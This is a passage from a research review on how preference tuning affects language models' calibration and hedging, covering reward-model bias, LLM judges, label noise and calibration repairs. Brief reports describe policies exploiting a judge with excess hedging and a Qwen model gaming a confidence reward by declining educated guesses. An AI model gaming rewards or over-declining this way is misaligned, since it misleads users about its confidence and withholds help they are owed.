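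In a more direct test, the researchers added requests for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model's bias could affect the scores the policy gave. For direct answers, Llama3-8B's average confidence reached 99.7% by the same estimate, compared with 94.1% before RLHF and 95.2% after ordinary PPO, and its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B's average rose less, from 94.7% before RLHF to 96.6%. A biased reward model can therefore train extreme overconfidence, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the training prompts.

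Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. One retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence attached:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This rewards high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other fix leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from a reply, computes the reward r, and then adjusts it:

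adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A reply with a stated confidence of 90% gains 0.8 if its reward is one point above average and loses 0.8 if its reward is one point below.

For Llama3-8B's direct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.173 with ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy hardly changed. Adding the confidence terms to DPO reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.291 to 0.104 and lowered it on five of the six datasets for direct answers.

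Both fixes treat a preferred or high-scoring reply as if it were correct. With the retraining loss, the 80 labels for A in the running example reward high confidence in A, and the 20 labels for B reward low confidence in A. The best gap between the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of A is again ln 4, or 1.39. For B, the gap is the same size but favors the low-confidence version. If labelers split 50–50, the gap is zero for both replies, and training doesn't change the model's stated confidence. The method therefore teaches the model to express doubt about unpopular replies, but not about evenly divided questions.

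Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model instead. They average its internal representations of hedged answers and of plain ones, and treat the difference as the direction that encodes hedging. They then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. Afterward, all five models favored plain wording on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they had ranked wrongly. Zhou and colleagues suggest changing the data, by training labelers to notice their bias and adding more examples of appropriate doubt. They caution that simply swapping labels could introduce new biases.

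### Vague and many-sided replies

Reward models that penalize "I'm not sure" can still reward vague answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They wrote or collected 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research, and had GPT-4o write two answers of roughly equal length to each, one vague and one specific. On average, four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time.

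The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the same pairs, which is worse than chance. The human judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise, so the result may not reflect what ordinary labelers prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements receive fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove wrong, but they didn't test this explanation.

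Their fix adds training pairs in which a good reply is preferred to a deliberately vague version of the rejected one. When they trained the reward models against vagueness, excessive length and jargon together, the share of vague answers chosen fell from about 61% to 38.5%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

A policy can also learn to hedge because hedging helps it avoid penalties for factual errors. *ClaimDiff-RL*, a 2026 paper on training models to caption images, compares the claims in captions and penalizes excess hedging to discourage policies from exploiting the judge this way. The number of uncertain phrases allowed without penalty grows with caption length. Each phrase beyond that number multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it to 61%.

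At least one language-model judge scores replies that cover several interpretations of a prompt higher than replies that ask the user to clarify. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues took prompts that were open to several interpretations and used GPT-4o to identify the two kinds of reply. The judge gave replies that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10 and requests for clarification 6.94. The researchers also read the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For six of these prompts, one of the replies asked for clarification, and that reply lost in five of the six cases.

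This is some evidence that judges prefer a compromise such as H to a clarifying question. But the comparison doesn't include replies that commit to one interpretation, so it doesn't show that covering several views beats answering directly. The two groups of replies may also have differed in length and quality. And scores can understate how useful a clarifying question is, since the user's next message may resolve the ambiguity.

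### How language-model judges treat doubt

Language models that write or check preference labels can add their own bias against answers that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, a 2024 study, inserted words of doubt or certainty into answers without changing their factual content. Five language models then judged whether each answer was right or wrong, using a reference answer. The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

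| Judge | Plain wording | Words of certainty | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges accepted answers that expressed doubt less often than plain ones, by 3 to 47 points. Human judges were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt. This is consistent with the bias that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data, because the human judges here were checking answers against a reference rather than choosing the reply they liked better. Clear criteria may be enough to stop people from penalizing doubt.

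Expressions of doubt can reverse a judge's comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's replies beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added words of doubt only to GPT-4o's replies, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A developer who used these verdicts as preference labels would train a model not to express doubt, even if no human labeler objected to it.

### Whether words of doubt carry information

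Recent models hedge, but their hedging is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version that left out what the question was about. "Of which tribe was this chief?", for example, omits Geronimo's name. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest and got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for clear questions.

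Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, where chance is 0.5. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.

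A model's hedging could accurately reflect its confidence even when the model is wrong about the facts. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by sampling more replies to the same question and calculating the share that didn't contradict the statement. For each phrase, such as "I think", they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it.

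The models did not use phrases such as "probably" and "perhaps" consistently to express particular levels of internal confidence. Average confidence was similar across phrases, and the average for a given phrase changed between tasks. GPT-5's average confidence for a phrase on one dataset differed from its confidence on new questions by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.26 when they came from other datasets.

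Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

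Liu and Cohan count repeated answers as high confidence, but preference tuning can also make a model repeat the same answer by reducing the variety of its outputs. They didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results don't show whether labels caused the mismatch.

### Hedging that developers ask for

A model may also hedge because its developers want it to. Zhang and colleagues note that systems such as Claude and GPT are instructed to avoid answering only one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt. This kind of hedging could appear even if every labeler preferred a direct answer.

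Labeling guidelines can influence a model through the labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 paper on generating preference data, includes instructions for rating a reply's honesty. The rater must judge whether the reply's confidence matches its correctness, treating phrases such as "probably" as signs of doubt and their absence as confidence. A high score for a hedged reply may then reflect the instructions rather than the rater's own taste.

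Developers can also set the reward for admitting doubt directly. *Honesty over Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on teaching models when not to answer, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should decline when p is below λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 100. The developer's choice of λ determines how often the model declines, and disagreement among labelers plays no part.

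Such rewards can also produce too much caution. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a July 2026 paper, describes a small Qwen model that learned to exploit a reward based on its stated confidence. By the end of training, it answered when moderately confident but declined to make educated guesses on other questions. The evidence is three hand-picked examples, which the paper calls representative.

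Researchers could test whether a model's hedging comes from labelers' preferences or from guidelines by having two groups label the same pairs, one with instructions about uncertainty and one without, and tuning the same starting model on each set of labels. If only the model trained on the instructed group's labels hedged, the instructions would be responsible. Researchers could also keep the instructions fixed and vary how evenly labelers split, with a compromise answer included in the comparisons. Hedging caused by disagreement should increase as the split approaches 50–50, while hedging caused by a rule, such as one about political topics, should appear even where labelers agree.

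Comparing saved versions of a model from each stage of training would also help, because hedging that appears during supervised fine-tuning can't come from preference labels. Zhou and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared training stages and found that words of doubt became less common relative to words of certainty after RLHF. But they didn't separate labelers' own tastes from the instructions the labelers followed, or measure whether the labelers disagreed.

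## Whether label noise explains the loss of calibration

Tuning also makes a model's answer probabilities less reliable, regardless of how the model words its answers. Plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after RLHF than before. Later reports mostly leave out calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which outside researchers can test.

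### Confidence before and after tuning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pretrained models and their tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the tokens in its answer. They also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, tuned |
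|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The paper's accuracy figures are less dependable. In one table, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after tuning, but in another it rises on both datasets that make up the test. The model's calibration error rises more than tenfold in both tables.

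Some of the increase comes from the chat format rather than the model's weights. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models in their usual chat format and with a bare question-and-answer prompt. They attribute most of the extra confident errors to the weights, but their counts suggest a smaller share. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones.

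Multiple-choice tests show a similar loss. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pretrained models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 before tuning and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. Gemma-3-12B's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

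The size of the loss depends on the test, because a model that is 90% sure of everything looks much better calibrated on an easy test than on a hard one. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.198 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.320 on GPQA. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.108 for the same model.

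### How much each stage contributes

These comparisons treat all tuning as one step, including supervised fine-tuning, where noisy preference labels can't cause a loss of calibration. Huang and colleagues also tested Tulu-3-8B, which Allen AI built from Llama-3.1-8B, using the public versions from each stage of training. A calibrated model should be wrong no more than 5% of the time when it is at least 95% sure of an answer, so the last column is a simple check on calibration.

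| Stage | Entropy of first token (nats) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 3.63 | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1.94 | 852 | 13% |

Nearly half of the fall in entropy came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO produced 46% of the extra confident errors, and the other two stages, which used no preference labels, produced the rest.

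Zephyr, built from Mistral-7B, showed a different pattern, with confident errors falling from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and then rising to 655 after DPO. Answer length makes these counts hard to compare, because the pretrained model answered in about 3 tokens, the supervised one in about 10 and the DPO one in 30 to 40. Filler words with several natural alternatives lower the average token probability of a long answer. That average is also hard to interpret for long answers, since a 40-token reply that averages 95% per token has a total probability of only 13%.

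A measure based on meaning avoids this problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. They compared three models from the Zephyr family. The pretrained and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated and only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, so most of the loss of calibration in this family came from the preference stage.

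Tuned models aren't always overconfident by this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through grade-school math problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though a fair number of samples gave other answers.

Further preference tuning can also slightly improve calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, covering seven benchmark tasks.

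| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for telling right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what either method would do to a well-calibrated model.

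Papers on repairing calibration may overstate how common poor calibration is, because researchers need poorly calibrated models to test a repair. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose four such models. They did not use the official Llama-3.1-8B, partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

### The argument from noise, step by step

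The argument for blaming label noise is that preference labels contain many mistakes, which distort the reward gaps a model learns and make the policy too sure of its preferred replies. This overconfidence would then carry over to factual questions, where accuracy doesn't rise to match it.

The labels contain mistakes, but nobody knows how many. In a recent check by Cho and colleagues, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 UltraFeedback labels. The reward model makes mistakes too, so this figure isn't the labels' error rate.

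Labeling mistakes also change the reward gaps, but random mistakes usually shrink them, and reward models trained on deliberately flipped labels became less confident. If a model averages over random flips, the flips should offset some of the overconfidence that tuning produces, so something else must be raising confidence.

The last step, from preferences to factual questions, is plausible but poorly tested. Xiao and colleagues argue that if a policy learns to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies, it will do the same with the options in a multiple-choice question. This would explain the overconfidence they measured, but they did not vary the preference training to test it.

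#### Memorized labels

Noise doesn't shrink the gaps if the model memorizes each label separately. Huang and colleagues proved, much as Fisch and colleagues did, that DPO keeps widening the gap on a pair whose label never changes. They then trained a tuned Mistral-7B on the same preference data for ten passes. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

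The experiment shows that long training on fixed labels can damage calibration, but not that mistaken labels are responsible. Training repeatedly on a correct label widens the margin in the same way. A model that memorizes a flipped label becomes confident in the worse reply, so noise adds confident mistakes, but confidence would rise even without noise. The experiment didn't vary the amount of noise, so it can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of long training.

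Huang and colleagues also tried to stop the growth by capping the margin, with a lower cap for prompts on which the reference model was uncertain. With the cap, ECE reached 0.363 after ten passes and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. An overconfident model's average confidence can be estimated by adding its ECE to its accuracy, which gives 83.9% with or without the cap. By this estimate, the cap lowered ECE only by preserving accuracy.

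#### Chance majorities

Noise can also contribute when a small sample of labels favors one answer by chance. Suppose labelers can't tell which of two factual answers is right and choose at random. If 55 of 100 happen to choose A, the learned reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. With a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the policy gives A 55% of the time at β = 1 but 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Over many such questions, the favored answer is right half the time, so at β = 0.1 confidence exceeds accuracy by 38 percentage points.

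Random flips shrink the real differences between replies but not the chance variation, so these accidents matter more. In the example above, noise determines which reply wins, but most of the unjustified confidence comes from the small β.

#### Mistakes that lean one way

Flips can widen a gap if they favor one reply. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a model in which the two directions have different flip rates. In the notation used here, the share of recorded labels that favor A is

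q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p)

where ε_A is the probability that a preference for A ends up as a label for B, and ε_B is the probability of the reverse. Suppose A sounds more certain than B, and half of the 20 labelers who would prefer B on careful reflection choose A because of it. Then ε_A is 0, ε_B is 50%, and q is 0.9. The learned gap is 2.20 instead of 1.39.

Biased mistakes can also teach the wrong preference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label flips that were more common on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips moved DPO's learned preference away from the true one.

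Reward models' bias toward confident wording fits this pattern and could raise a model's confidence. A shared bias therefore explains the loss of calibration better than random noise does, although both count as label noise if labelers would change their choices on reflection.

### Overconfidence without noisy labels

Training can also produce overconfidence when every label is correct. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and the right answer is A on 60 of them and B on 40. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, always answering A earns 0.60 on average, while answering A 60% of the time earns only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The policy with the highest average reward therefore puts all its probability on A, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

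The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so the best choice here is 60% for A and 40% for B, which is perfectly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues use this property to explain why pretrained models are well calibrated. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, it could reduce its loss just by lowering its confidence on them. They prove that no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss of a perfectly calibrated model.

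They argue that pretraining finds such easy improvements when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Parts of this argument are still conjecture. It doesn't cover DPO or reinforcement learning, though it doesn't imply that these methods must harm calibration.

#### Preference is not correctness

DPO's loss does reward accurate probabilities, but they are probabilities of labelers' choices. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer the better-written of two answers, and the better-written answer is correct 60% of the time. At β = 1, a policy that matched the labelers would be 30 points overconfident, even if every labeler had correctly recorded which answer they preferred. A smaller β would make the policy more overconfident.

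The experiment by Xie and colleagues separates the effect of the training objective from that of noisy labels better than most. The training questions had known answers, and for open-ended tasks the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions. On the same data, the model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.117 after DPO, a difference that disagreement among labelers can't explain.

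#### Right-or-wrong rewards

Some reinforcement learning uses a program to check each answer instead of preference labels. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems, using GRPO, and tested it on a competition-level exam. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error (ECE counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy) rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved.

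Such rewards don't make this result inevitable. Ma and colleagues argue that they do, because the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct reply, but their proof shows only that such a policy is among the best. A policy that divides its probability among several correct replies earns the same reward. Training can still drift toward one of those replies, as Sinha and colleagues found.

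Tulu-3's confident errors also rose 37% after its last training stage, which used checkable answers. Both models had already been tuned in other ways, so earlier labels may have had some effect. But confidence rose further during training without labelers, so noisy labels aren't necessary for overconfidence to grow. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that developers have to train for calibration because a correctness reward doesn't produce it.

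Benchmarks add a similar incentive. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, most of them give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who choose among training methods by benchmark score will tend to favor models that guess, even if the preference labels contain no noise.

### What repairs calibration

The simplest repair is a single temperature. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

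p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. In the running example at β = 0.1, a temperature of 10 would turn odds of a million to one back into 4 to 1. Developers usually choose the temperature by testing the model on questions with known answers.

Xiao and colleagues compared this with two ways of training the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and label smoothing does the same with a slightly softened target. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same sources.

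| Model | Original | Single temperature | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the recalibrated models beat the originals 46% to 62% of the time. Restoring calibration therefore didn't undo most of the gains from preference tuning.

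More intensive training on correct answers can make calibration poor again. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the model to predict the text of the questions, accuracy reached about 90% but calibration was poor. Adding a penalty for calibration error improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

#### Limits of a single temperature

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a temperature fitted on one dataset generally doesn't suit another. Xiao and colleagues' results on this are mixed. On a science test they hadn't used for fitting, temperature scaling reduced Vicuna's ECE from 0.085 to 0.022 but Olmo 2's only from 0.133 to 0.116.

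Jin and colleagues therefore adjust the model during training. They train it on correct answers, and they adjust temperature-like settings to increase the entropy of its predictions on separate questions. Raising entropy alone would eventually make the model answer at random, so the training on correct answers constrains the increase.

#### The pretrained model as a guide

The pretrained model can help find the temperature even when no correct answers are available. Luo and colleagues compared tuned and pretrained models layer by layer. When both models chose the same answer, their internal predictions stayed similar, and the tuned model mainly became more confident at the end of the network. Their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer when they chose different answers.

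An earlier method fits the temperature by matching the tuned model's confidence to the pretrained model's, using only questions where the two models agree. It reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.108 to 0.078. Luo and colleagues also use the questions where the models disagree. For those, they match how support for the chosen answer is spread across the later layers rather than matching the final confidence. This reduced ECE to 0.029, close to the 0.015 achieved by fitting the temperature with correct answers.

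Hu and colleagues used the pretrained model more directly, by averaging its weights with those of the tuned model. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, an average weighted 70% toward the tuned model had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model alone. Accuracy also rose, from 29.1% to 33.0%. The best merged model predicted the distribution of human answers better than either original model, scoring 20.4 against 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the pretrained one.

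#### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward calibration as well as correctness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward used by one such method, RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers that average.

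Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy compared with ordinary GRPO. They prove that for an overconfident model, under certain assumptions, the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Their method has the model state its confidence after its answer, and trains the answer and the confidence with separate rewards. The target for confidence depends partly on the share of sampled answers to the same question that were right. The method reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE on five math benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy.

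#### What the repairs imply about the cause

None of these methods corrects preference labels, so developers can restore much of the lost calibration without removing label noise. Adjusting a single temperature works, which suggests that much of the error is excess confidence in a ranking that is still useful, as a small β should produce. The pretrained model is also a useful guide, which suggests that it had information about uncertainty that tuning obscured.

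But the success of temperature scaling doesn't show why a model became overconfident, because a higher temperature would also reduce the confidence of a model that had memorized noisy labels. Researchers first popularized the method for image classifiers, which can become overconfident when training continues after their loss on new data has started to rise. Some temperatures also transfer poorly, which suggests that the problem is more than a uniform increase in scale.

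### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of random label noise by starting with one supervised model and one set of preference pairs with trusted labels. They would flip 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels at random, run the same DPO training on each version, and measure each policy's ECE and output entropy on new questions. They would also need to measure accuracy and average confidence separately, because flipped labels could lower accuracy and so raise ECE even if confidence stayed the same.

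If models average over noise, confidence should fall and entropy should rise as the flip rate increases. If memorized mistakes cause the overconfidence, the model should become more confident in wrong answers at higher flip rates, especially late in training. If the objective is the main cause, most of the overconfidence should appear even with no flips. To test for shared bias, a second set of runs could use the same flip rates but concentrate the mistakes on replies that sound less certain.

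The choice of β could hide the effect. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy in the running example stays almost certain of A even with 30% of the labels flipped, so ECE would barely change. The experiment therefore needs several values of β, including some near 1.

A brief search found no published experiment like this. Earlier work that varied the flip rate measured the calibration of reward models, or the win rates and ranking accuracy of policies. Cho and colleagues came fairly close. They flipped 20% of the labels and trained models with DPO and with their own method. They then measured benchmark scores and how well their method identified the flipped pairs (AUROC 0.73), but not the policies' ECE or entropy. Researchers who still have policies trained at several flip rates could fill much of this gap by repeatedly sampling those policies' answers to factual questions.
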